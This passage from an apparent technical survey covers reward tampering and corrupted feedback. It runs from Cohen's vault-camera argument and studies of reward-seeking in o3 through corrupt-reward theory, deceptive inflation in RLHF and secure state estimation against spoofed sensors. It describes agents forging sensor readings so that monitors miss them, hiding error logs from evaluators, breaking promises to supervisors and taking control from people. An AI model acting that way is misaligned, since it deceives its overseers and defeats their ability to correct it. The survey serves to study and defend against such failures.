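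One of the interviewers suggested training the agent on examples of the paper trick, labeled as not real reward. Cohen replied that someone has to send that label too, perhaps by pressing a button. The proximal model then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which again fits all the data. He thought that enough such complications might make the proximal model too elaborate for an agent ever to consider, and said he would like to see people study this.

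The first four assumptions are enough to get an agent to test the camera and adopt the proximal model. With the last two added, the best plan for an agent with a long horizon is to take control away from people, because it does best if the reading stays high for good and people would switch it off if they noticed the tampering. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as an agent that outcompetes people for resources such as energy. Cohen doubts that a weaker agent would tamper, because it would expect to be shut down. A simple calculation supports this when detection is likely. Over 100 steps, an agent that could earn an honest reward of 0.9 per step gains from forging only if the forgery lasts more than 90 steps. But the risk of shutdown deters an agent only if somebody would notice the forgery. An agent whose forged readings look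 like honest ones to every monitor runs little risk of shutdown and needs to control only the camera.

### The objection that trained agents do not aim at reward

In the same interview, a host raised with Cohen the researcher Alex Turner's objection that trained agents do not optimise reward. Many training methods compute a reward after the agent has acted, then adjust the agent's network to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. The network need never receive the reward as an input. The host compared this to breeding from the best dog in each litter, where the dogs get better at the task without learning that anyone is scoring them.

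Suppose an owner trains an agent to guard a diamond for a thousand nights with no photograph in reach. Each reward strengthens whatever led the agent to guard. If a photograph later turns up, no reward has strengthened a tendency to tape it over the camera. The agent may keep guarding out of habit, or because training has given it the aim of keeping the diamond safe, which the photograph would not do. It might also avoid the photograph deliberately, if it can foresee that a reward for taping it up would train it to stop guarding.

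The delusion-box inequality and Claim 6 hold despite this objection, since they concern agents that maximise observed reward by definition. But the objection casts doubt on whether training produces such agents. It applies best to *model-free* methods, which adjust behaviour directly from rewards without predicting what actions will lead to. In an online discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, one participant cited AlphaZero as a counterexample, because this game-playing program chooses moves by searching ahead for the best predicted result. However, AlphaZero searches only over board positions, so it could never discover a way to tamper with the scoring.

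Another participant argued that a model-free method can produce a network that pursues reward. In one example, there are two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull left, and keeps pulling left after the levers swap. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can take the history of its own rewards as input. If it trains through many swaps, it learns to change levers after perhaps five failures, with no further adjustment to its weights. The second network does respond to reward as such, but the example cannot show that it would choose a forged reward over a real one, because getting the reward is the same as doing the task here.

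Cohen's own reply concerns agents that have to work out what their task is. An agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and it can interfere with that observation even if nobody calls it reward. He regards "it wants to win at chess" and "it believes that reward comes from winning at chess" as two descriptions of the same agent, one with an enormous built-in bias towards the distal model. On this view, he and Turner disagree mainly about the third assumption, which concerns how strongly training favours the intended goal over a reading that has always matched it. The objection cannot settle that question in the vault, because over a thousand nights without tampering, an agent that wants the diamond and an agent that wants a "diamond" reading would receive the same reward.

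The interviewers also raised human evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly do not aim at it. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that have been lived. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training program with a model of the world could test a policy on situations that have not yet occurred.

One part of the objection is weaker for language models, because the text they are trained on before reinforcement learning includes a lot about rewards and graders, and training can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. To test for this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used documents to give models opposite beliefs about what their grader rewards and compared how the models behaved. In one task, a model had to break a promise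 to its supervisor to finish the job. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. The tendency to do what the grader was believed to reward grew over the course of reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that training can make a model's choices depend on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The promise task did not involve forging a sensor reading, but separate experiments do give models the chance to tamper.

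We also can't tell why a model sides with the grader just from seeing it do so. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that pursue it to protect some other aim, for instance to avoid modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes other aims that training could favour for the same reasons as reward-seeking, such as being deployed, whatever reward the model gets. An agent with that aim would also have a reason to tape up the photograph if it expected the owner to choose next year's guard from the camera footage.

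## Theory of learning: what false feedback hides about the true goal

An agent could treat the reward it observes as evidence of what its designers want, rather than as the quantity to maximise, and try to work out the real goal. Such an agent gains nothing by fooling itself with a photograph, but it still has to decide which readings to believe. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies when this is possible.

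### A reward signal that can be wrong

Their model, the *corrupt reward Markov decision process*, gives each state s a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers want. A corruption function C turns this into the reward the agent observes:

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)).

Where the feedback is accurate, C leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C turns every true reward there into 1. The agent always knows which state it is in, unlike in the vault, but it never sees the true reward.

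An agent's score is its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for the world it is in. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the worlds it might face.

For a case with two states, let the robot spend each step in the kitchen or in the shower. It observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Two worlds fit these readings:

| | True reward in the kitchen | True reward in the shower | Sensor |
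|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 | accurate |
| World B | 1 | 0 | reversed |

A robot that spends a share f of its time in the shower earns f per step in world A and 1 − f in world B. The best policy earns 1 in either world, so the regrets are 1 − f and f. These add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. A robot that flips a coin at every step has a regret of 0.5 in both worlds, and no learning method can guarantee less, because the two worlds look the same whatever the robot does.

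### The no-free-lunch theorem

The same pairing works for any world μ. Its twin μ⁻ has the same states, actions and transitions, but a reversed true reward and a corruption function that undoes the reversal:

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x).

The observed reward in the twin is

C⁻ₛ(Ṙ⁻(s)) = Cₛ(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)),

which is also the observed reward in μ. A policy chooses actions from the history of states, actions and observed rewards, so any policy produces the same distribution over histories in both worlds.

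At every step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. A policy that earns an expected total of G over t steps in μ therefore earns t − G in μ⁻. Let M be the most that any policy could earn in μ, and m the least. The most that any policy could earn in μ⁻ is t − m, because the worst policy for a world is the best one for its twin. The policy's regrets are

in μ: M − G

in μ⁻: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

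These add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the largest regret any policy could have in μ. If we take μ to be the world where M − m is greatest, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the greatest possible regret.

The proof requires the twin to be a world the agent might face. Everitt and colleagues ensure this by allowing every reward function and every corruption function. They find the result unsurprising, since under such a broad assumption the observed reward has no particular connection to the true one. More data does not help, because both worlds give every history the same probability. A robot that starts out thinking world A is nine times as likely as world B will still think so after a million steps.

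### Limits on corruption

To do better, the designers have to rule out some worlds. The paper's main assumption is that the observed reward is always right in a set of *safe states*, such as those in which the agent is back in the lab, and that at most q of the other, *risky* states are corrupt. The shower violates the seemingly natural alternative assumption that the observed reward is never far from the true one, because its observed reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

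If q is 1, the robot can rule out world B, in which both readings are false. The true rewards of the kitchen and the shower could still be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. The shower is at least as good as the kitchen in each case, so the robot has enough information to choose the shower.

With more states, the assumption may not be enough. Suppose ten risky states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, at most two of them are corrupt, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. After exploring, an agent that maximises expected true reward would typically settle in the state that shows 1. But the readings would be the same in a world where that state's true reward is 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, as the assumption allows, yet the agent gets 0.9 less reward per step than it could. With n risky states, the loss is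 1 − 1/n per step, and it is the same for an agent that maximises observed reward. Under almost any prior, the agent comes to prefer some reading, and that reading is false in some allowed world.

An agent with an accurate prior might rarely face such a world. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the corrupt states in their examples are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random.

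### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it, so if that reading is false, no other reading can contradict it. With *decoupled feedback*, an agent in one state can receive a report about the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how much showering is worth.

Suppose the robot receives the report "kitchen 0, shower 1" in both rooms, and at most one room corrupts the reports received there. At least one report is right, and since they are identical, both are. More generally, if at most q states corrupt reports, the agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can get a report on each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. With more than 2q reports, at most q are wrong and the correct ones all agree, so a majority vote gives the true reward.

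The benefit depends on the source of feedback. A person who evaluates the agent's behaviour back in the lab can report on any state from a safe state. Watching a supervisor act is less useful, because the agent mainly learns about states within reach of the current one. If corruption has no limit, the agent again can't distinguish accurate reports from reports that are false in the same way everywhere.

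The paper leaves open what happens when the agent cannot see its state or can influence the corruption, and both are true in the vault. An owner in a secure office can tell the agent that a missing diamond is worth nothing, even if a photograph of it is in front of the camera. This teaches the agent the goal, but not whether the diamond is still there.

A learner also has to use the extra data properly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gave language models a game with two buttons, one of which earns a point. When the reports flip after round four, either the winning button has changed or the scorekeeper has started to lie, and both explanations fit all later reports. A verified record of one round's true result shows which explanation is right. The model Qwen2.5-72B caught the lying scorekeeper every time. But when nothing had changed and the record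 confirmed the report, it called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38 per cent of the time. It never did this when the prompt stated the answer. Its accuracy in this honest case fell from 84 to 40 per cent when the record covered round six instead of round five, which should make no difference. The models had to answer with one letter, without writing out any reasoning, so a model that reasons first might do better.

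### Separating the question from the action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to individual actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, then adjusts its policy using only the rating.

Suppose guarding has an approval of 1 and pressing a button has an approval of 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step. An agent that receives ratings for the actions it carries out sees 1 for guarding and 10 for the button, so it learns to press the button. With decoupling, an agent that presses the button half the time adds an average of 5 to the ratings it receives for each action. Guarding then averages 6 and the button 5, so guarding keeps its one-point lead.

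In the general proof, the expected policy update contains an extra term equal to the average corruption times the average of ∇ log π(k | s), where k is the action the agent asks about. The term splits into these two averages because the two draws are independent. The average of ∇ log π(k | s) is always zero, so the expected update is the same as it would be with honest ratings.

The result assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every rating, whichever action the agent asks about. If the button raised only the ratings of button-pressing, the protection would fail. Uesato and colleagues, who also tested the method in a simulated 3D world, acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption do not fit this assumption. The supervisor must also understand the environment well enough to judge an action by its long-term consequences.

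### Choosing at random among good options

When better feedback is not available, Everitt and colleagues suggest *quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor. A quantilising agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, instead of picking the state with the highest observed reward.

To bound the regret, they assume that the agent can reach and stay in any state, and that high rewards are common, with at least a share 1 − δ of states paying δ or more. Out of |S| states, at least (1 − δ)|S| then qualify and at most q of those are corrupt. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

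δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which limits the regret to 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))². With one corrupt state in a thousand, δ is about 0.97 and at least 32 states qualify. The agent loses at most about 0.03 by accepting a slightly lower reward and about 0.03 from the risk of picking the corrupt state, or about 0.06 in total.

The agent has to randomise over sources of reward, because randomising over actions may not help. If one action leads to an uncorrupted state and a hundred lead to the same corrupt state, random actions nearly always lead to the corrupt one. A quantiliser that picks at random between the two states goes to the uncorrupted one half the time.

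The paper's simulations use a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile shows a reward of 1 and is worth 0, while one, two or four goal tiles are worth 0.9 each. Empty tiles pay 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs:

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard method | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with softmax (more random) choices | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
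| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and observed a reward of about 0.92. The quantilisers usually did much better, but their results varied greatly from run to run. The formula gives δ = 0.8, which worked best with four goal tiles and very badly with one. The formula's assumption does not hold in this grid, because most tiles give a reward of only 0.1. Quantilisation needs legitimate ways of getting a high reward to outnumber corrupt ones, so it would be less effective for an agent that discovers many ways to tamper.

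More recent work replaces the limit on the number of corrupt states with an assumption about correlation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which the observed reward must correlate with the true one in the situations that a reference policy encounters. The paper notes that the earlier method gives only a weak guarantee against the worst observed reward that meets this condition. In the vault example, the condition can rule out little. If the reference policy always guards, the camera reading always matches whether the diamond is there, but the condition doesn't limit how the two may differ on nights with a photograph. The correlation would be useful only if the agent stayed close to the reference policy.

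### Judges who see only part of what happened

Many language models are trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the agent is trained to maximise that function. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when the people see only part of each run.

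In their model, an evaluator who sees an observation trace o forms a belief B(s | o) about which sequence of states s produced it. The evaluator works out the expected return under that belief, where the return G(s) is the total true reward of the sequence. The probability of preferring trace o to trace o′ is

σ(β · [(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)]),

where (B·G)(o) is the expected return, β sets how consistently the evaluator picks the better-looking run, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw the states themselves. If each state always produces the same observation, it therefore learns how good each run *looks*, and the agent learns to maximise apparent return.

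A policy can go wrong in two ways compared with the truly best one. In *deceptive inflation*, it looks better than the best policy and makes the evaluator overestimate its runs more. In *overjustification*, it makes the evaluator underestimate its runs less than the best policy does, but its true return is lower.

Lang and colleagues illustrate both with an agent that installs software and an evaluator who sees only the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. With one choice of parameters, the return is 11 if both installations succeed and 1 if the agent stops after the drivers. If CUDA fails, the return is −4 when the log shows the error and −5 when the agent suppresses it. The log is the same whether the agent suppresses a CUDA failure or stops after the drivers.

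In the first case below, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees no message about it assigns a probability of 0.5 to a hidden failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully one time in ten, and the evaluator raises that probability to 0.9.

| Policy | True return, case 1 | Apparent return, case 1 | True return, case 2 | Apparent return, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
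| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The first case is an example of deceptive inflation, because hiding errors looks best although logging them is better. In the second case, an example of overjustification, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but a suspicious evaluator would take its silence for a hidden failure. The agent therefore tries an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it is hiding nothing.

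Lang and colleagues prove that whenever RLHF selects a worse policy over the truly best one, at least one of these failures occurs. Apparent return minus true return equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. This difference is larger for a policy that looks better but is worse, so that policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the result as an inequality in which the extra evaluation error is at least as large as the loss in true return. In the first case above, the extra error is 1.5 and the loss is 0.5.

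More suspicion can fix the first case, but not the vault. Logging errors looks better than hiding them once the evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability above 5/6. In the vault, if an owner who sees a "diamond" reading believes with probability x that the diamond is there, guarding has an apparent return of 0.9x and taping has x. Taping looks better for every x above zero because the photograph always produces a "diamond" reading, and no other reading looks better. An owner who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would give taping its true value of 0.4, but would have little need for the camera.

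Li and colleagues propose adding a monitor that examines the full run, and a verifier that checks the monitor's accusations and penalises the agent for those it confirms. With a perfect verifier, the agent has no reason to deceive if the expected penalty exceeds what it gains from evaluation error. In the first software case, an average penalty above 1.5 would be enough. The guarantee can still hold with an imperfect verifier if its error is too small to make a false accusation score better than a correct one and the penalty remains large enough. However, the monitor has to see evidence of the deception that the original evaluator missed.

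*RLHS* (2025) also assumes that evaluators observe only part of what happens, and has them give feedback after seeing simulated consequences. This would help the vault's owner only if the simulation correctly predicted what was behind the photograph.

### What remains ambiguous when the evaluator's beliefs are known

Designers who knew exactly what the evaluator believes could correct for it. The choices would then tell them the expected return B·G for every trace, up to a constant, but different return functions can have the same expected returns. Lang and colleagues show that a return function G̃ fits all the choices exactly when

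G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ. Here ker B contains the functions whose expected value is zero after every possible trace, and im Γ contains those that come from adding up a reward for each state. They call this intersection the *ambiguity*.

In the software example, the evaluator's choices fit more than one set of returns. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent turned on error suppression, and both kinds of success are worth 11. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, returns of 0 without suppression and 22 with it fit the choices just as well, because the average is still 11. An agent trained on those returns would suppress errors, even though its designers had modelled the evaluator perfectly.

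Two runs can leave the same log without creating ambiguity. In another example, successfully installing NumPy, a numerical package, leaves the same log as not attempting the installation. Comparisons between other runs determine the value of stopping early, and the value of the successful installation follows from that.

Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs, in four settings with simulated evaluators. Ordinary RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all four. The corrected version found the best policy in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck because ambiguity remained. In the fourth, its policy still hid errors. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

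People do not hold probability distributions over every possible sequence of states, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes their beliefs about *features* instead, such as whether a diamond is present. The ambiguity about the true goal disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the observations, treated as vectors, can be combined to give the true features of every possible run.

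The vault meets this condition if the owner cares only about the diamond. The owner is sure the diamond is gone after an "empty" reading and believes with probability 0.68 that it is there after a "diamond" reading. If the owner rates these readings 0 and 0.68, a learner that knows these beliefs can infer that a missing diamond is worth 0 and a present one is worth 0.68/0.68 = 1. The learner recovers the owner's goal even though the camera gives the same reading for a diamond and a photograph of one. An agent with this goal and an accurate model of what guarding and taping do would guard. If the designers had not ruled out that the owner likes photographs, the same ratings would not be enough to identify the goal.

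This requires someone to choose the right features and know the evaluator's beliefs about them. Lang and Forré relax both requirements by allowing any model that *covers* the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, even if it uses different features. If such a model also leaves no ambiguity, it gives the correct returns. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, since a person's concepts might be linear combinations of its features. They present this as a preliminary proposal and do not test it.

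## Control theory: recovering the state when some sensors lie

In the learning results, an agent needed more than 2q reports about a state to outvote q corrupt ones. The same threshold appears in control theory, the engineering of steering physical systems such as vehicles and power grids. These systems often have dozens of sensors. Engineers ask how many *spoofed sensors*, whose reported values an attacker chooses, a system can have before nobody can work out its true state.

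### One number read by several sensors

Suppose three thermometers in a tank read 5, 5 and 9, and at most one of them is spoofed. If there is no noise, the two intact thermometers must agree, so the temperature is 5. With only two thermometers, reading 5 and 9, either could be the spoofed one. Four thermometers that read 5, 5, 9 and 9 leave the same ambiguity if two may be spoofed, because an attacker who controls two can make them agree. A fifth thermometer would resolve it. In general, finding the true temperature when up to q sensors may be spoofed takes at least 2q + 1 sensors in total.

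This rule covers the worst case. If at most one of two thermometers is spoofed, they are enough to determine the temperature when they agree, like the robot's two identical reports. But the attacker controls whether they agree.

### States that change over time

Most systems have a state made up of several numbers, and each sensor measures only some of them. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, used a linear model with a state x of n numbers and a vector y of readings from p sensors:

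xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ

yₜ = C xₜ + eₜ.

The matrix A determines how the state changes, C determines what each sensor measures, and e contains the attacker's changes to the readings. An intact sensor's entry in e is always 0, while a spoofed sensor's entry can be any number and can change at every step. The attacker controls the same set of at most q sensors throughout, but nobody else knows which ones. Fawzi and colleagues consider a fixed set realistic because taking over another sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state.

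A *decoder* is any method of calculating the initial state from the readings. Once the decoder has the initial state, A gives all the later ones. The model counts q attacks as *correctable* over T steps if some decoder always returns the true initial state, whatever that state is and whatever the attacker does with q sensors or fewer. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when, for every nonzero state z,

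|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q.

Here supp denotes the set of sensors with a nonzero reading. For every nonzero initial state, more than 2q sensors must have a nonzero reading at least once in the T steps. Because the model is linear, the difference between the readings from two initial states equals the readings from the difference between those states. The condition therefore requires any two distinct initial states to produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

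For example, the state of a cart that rolls at constant speed consists of its position and its speed. Three position sensors cannot determine the speed from one reading each, but with a second reading, any difference in position or speed shows up on all three, so one attack is correctable. With one position sensor and ten speedometers instead, no attack is correctable, because two carts with the same speed and different positions differ only on the position sensor.

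### Two worlds with the same readings

To prove that the condition is necessary, suppose it fails, so that some nonzero state z shows up on at most 2q sensors. Split those sensors into two groups, a and b, of at most q sensors each. Then consider two worlds, in which the attacker controls different groups:

| Sensors | World 1: the initial state is z, and the attacker controls group b | World 2: the initial state is 0, and the attacker controls group a |
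|---|---|---|
| Group a | true readings of z | forged readings, copied from z |
| Group b | forged readings of 0 | true readings of 0 |
| All others | 0 | 0 |

Every sensor gives the same readings in both worlds at every step, so the two worlds are indistinguishable runs. The attacker tampers with at most q sensors in each. A decoder that corrected q attacks would therefore have to return z in the first world and 0 in the second, which is impossible because it receives the same readings in both.

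For the converse, suppose two different initial states could produce the same readings, each with at most q spoofed sensors. Without spoofing, their readings would differ only on sensors spoofed in one case or the other, and there are at most 2q of these. If the condition holds, no such pair exists.

No state can affect the readings of more than p sensors, so q must be less than p/2. Waiting longer than n steps never raises the number of correctable attacks. Fawzi and colleagues also show that almost all choices of A and C reach the maximum, the largest whole number below p/2, which is 17 for a system with 35 sensors.

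In real systems, however, A and C are not random. The same paper tests a standard model of a power network with 35 sensors, one of which measures a generator's rotor angle. The other 34 alone cannot determine the state. An attacker who knows this needs to control only that one sensor, so in the worst case the network cannot correct even a single attack.

Steering the system without first estimating its state does not avoid the limit. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if a controller drives the state to zero fast enough despite attacks on any q sensors, then q attacks are correctable. A trusted controller that reads the state over secure wiring can sometimes raise the limit. It changes how the system evolves so that a remote monitor, which gets its readings over a vulnerable network, can correct the maximum number of attacks.

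### How many states remain possible

Later papers state the condition in terms of removing sensors. A system is *observable* if intact readings determine its state, and *k-sparse observable* if it remains observable after any k sensors are removed. Correcting q attacks requires 2q-sparse observability. This is the same condition as before, because removing every sensor that responds to z would make z indistinguishable from 0.

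When the condition fails, the readings can still narrow down the state. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, call a state *plausible* if it fits the readings of at least p − q sensors, since at least that many are intact. To list the plausible states, one takes each set of p − q sensors in turn and finds the states that match all of their readings. There are three cases, which the thermometers illustrate for one spoofed sensor:

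| System | Plausible states | Example with q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not q-sparse observable | possibly infinitely many | one thermometer reads 5, and the temperature could be anything |
| q-sparse observable | finitely many | two read 5 and 9, and the temperature is 5 or 9 |
| 2q-sparse observable | exactly one | three read 5, 5 and 9, and the temperature is 5 |

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that the 2q condition is too strict and that q-sparse observability is enough, even with more than half of the sensors spoofed. But the theorem proves only that the true state is on a finite list. In one of Liu's examples, the state has two components, which we can read as a cart's position and speed, and two of the three sensors are spoofed. The readings leave three candidates: (1, 2), (4, 2) and (3, 2). The first is correct, but the readings can't distinguish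 it from the other two. Liu accepts that nobody can identify the true state if it appears on the list only once.

Liu also objects that earlier proofs let the attacker control up to 2q sensors across the two worlds, although the attacked set is supposed to be fixed. The set is fixed within each world, but it can differ between them, because the worlds are alternative explanations of the same readings and the defender does not know which sensors are spoofed.

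Suppose an attacker controls q of a system's p sensors. The paper's practical proposal is to remove each possible group of q + 1 sensors in turn, calculate a candidate state from the sensors that remain, and look for a value that appears more than once. If the system is still observable after removing any q + 1 sensors, the true state appears at least p − q times. With four thermometers and two of them spoofed, readings of 5, 5, 9 and 7 would point to 5. This works against an attacker who forges each sensor separately, but an attacker who sets both spoofed thermometers to 9 makes 9 appear as often as 5.

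### Decoders and their cost

If the 2q condition holds, the readings determine the state, but a decoder still has to calculate it. The most direct decoder looks for the smallest set of spoofed sensors that would explain all the readings. Fawzi and colleagues prove that it corrects q attacks whenever any decoder can. But there can be too many sets to try. For example, there are about four quadrillion ways to choose 20 sensors from 60. Even finding out how many attacks can be corrected in a given system may require checking each of 2ᵖ sets of sensors, or about 34 billion for the power network.

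*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. It also separates the parts of the state that are easy to recover from those that are hard. The resulting algorithm, as Tan and colleagues explain, splits the state into parts that evolve independently. For each part, it computes a value from every sensor that can determine that part on its own, then takes the majority value. If each part has at least 2q + 1 such sensors, the majority value is always correct. Every system that meets the 2q condition also meets this requirement when each eigenvalue of A has only one independent eigenvector.

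When fewer sensors vote on a part of the state, spoofed sensors may form the majority there. Tan and colleagues therefore keep every value with enough votes, and accept a combination of values only if at most q sensors in total disagree with one or more of them. This gives exactly the plausible states, but the running time can again grow exponentially.

#### Minimising the total discrepancy

A faster approach comes from *compressed sensing*, a set of techniques for recovering mostly-zero signals from few measurements. It finds the state that minimises the total size of the sensors' disagreements with it, rather than the number of sensors that disagree. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves efficiently. For thermometers that read 5, 5 and 9, the total disagreement |5 − x| + |5 − x| + |9 − x| is smallest at x = 5, the median. Averaging the readings would give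 6.3, and an attacker could move that estimate as far as they liked by changing the spoofed reading.

The convex decoder can fail even when the 2q condition holds. Suppose two gauges read x and a third reads 10x. The true value is 0, and the attacker makes the third gauge show 10. Choosing the value that disagrees with the fewest gauges gives the right answer, because two gauges fit x = 0 and only one fits x = 1. The convex decoder instead minimizes the total size of the disagreements, which is 10 at x = 0 and only 2 at x = 1, so it returns 1. Fawzi and colleagues give the exact condition for success, which is that for every nonzero state, the absolute values of the untampered readings on any q sensors must add up to less than those on all the others. Dividing the third gauge's reading by 10 would satisfy that condition here.

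In simulations, the convex decoder did well against random attacks. For a random system with 20 sensors, it recovered every initial state within 15 steps when fewer than six sensors were spoofed. The theoretical maximum for 20 sensors is nine. In the power network, it recovered every state with up to four spoofed sensors and more than 90 per cent of them with up to twelve. But the spoofed sensors and their false values were random, and the rotor-angle sensor was never among them. These results show how the decoder handles faults and careless attacks. An attacker who knew A and C could choose sensors and values that do much more damage.

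#### Ruling out sets of sensors by logic

Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014) wanted a decoder that is always right when the 2q condition holds but rarely has to try every set of sensors. In *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, they used *satisfiability modulo theories*, which combines a solver for true-or-false constraints with one for equations over real numbers. The logical solver selects a set of sensors to treat as intact, and a least-squares calculation checks whether any state fits all their readings. If no state does, the calculation returns a *certificate*, a new constraint based on the conflict, and the logical solver selects another set.

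Suppose three thermometers read 5, 5 and 9, and at most one is spoofed. The solver might first propose that all three are intact. The check fails, and the simplest certificate would show only that at least one is spoofed. A better certificate shows that the first and third cannot both be intact. If the solver then marks the first as spoofed, the next check shows that the second and third also conflict. Since at most one is spoofed, it must be the third.

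Shoukry and colleagues show that there is always a conflict among at most p − 2q + 1 sensors, and their algorithm searches for one starting with the sensors that fit best. In simulations, including systems with 60 sensors and up to 20 of them spoofed, these shorter certificates reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 50 on average. Adding a second kind of certificate, which marks sensors as intact when enough of them agree, raised that factor to 75. The second kind requires 3q-sparse observability, because up to q spoofed sensors could agree with each other.

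The shorter certificates help in typical cases, but for 60 sensors and 20 attacks, the proven upper limit is about 8 quadrillion rounds with either these or the simplest certificates. The decoder that uses certificates is always right but isn't guaranteed to finish quickly. The convex decoder always finishes quickly, but it returned wrong states in several of the same paper's tests.

### What noise changes

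Two intact thermometers in a real tank might read 5.1 and 4.9, so a disagreement no longer proves that one of them is spoofed. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, deal with this by checking the readings over a long window. For each set of p − q sensors, they estimate the state from those sensors alone with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating a state from a model and noisy readings. They then look for a set whose readings differ from its own estimate, over that window, by no more than ordinary noise would explain.

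The chosen set may still contain a spoofed sensor. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015), the first version of this work, explains why this does little harm when the state is a single number. Any set of p − q sensors includes at least one intact sensor, since fewer than half are spoofed. If the attacker moved the estimate far from the true state, the intact sensor's readings would no longer fit it, and the set would fail the test. The average error is therefore at most slightly larger than that of the least informative set of p − q intact sensors. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because the attacker could make q useful sensors read zero, leaving the defender with only the rest. The result assumes that the attacker cannot predict future noise.

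Shoukry and colleagues treat noise that has a fixed limit and no particular distribution. An attack can then hide if it is small enough to pass for noise. Apart from rounding errors, their bound on the damage is

squared error ≤ 2ō · (1 + 2/(1 − Δ)) · ψ²,

where ψ is the limit on the noise and ō is the most that the calculation can magnify it. Δ is below 1 and is larger when the estimate relies more heavily on sensors that could be spoofed. If Δ is 0.5, the bound is 10ōψ², compared with ōψ² when every attack is large enough for the decoder to detect. Better sensors reduce ψ and so leave the attacker less room.

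A small error in the estimate can still have serious consequences. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which applies these conditions to learned controllers in mobile phone networks, points out that a safety guarantee can fail suddenly even when the estimate gradually loses accuracy.

### Attacks on commands as well as readings

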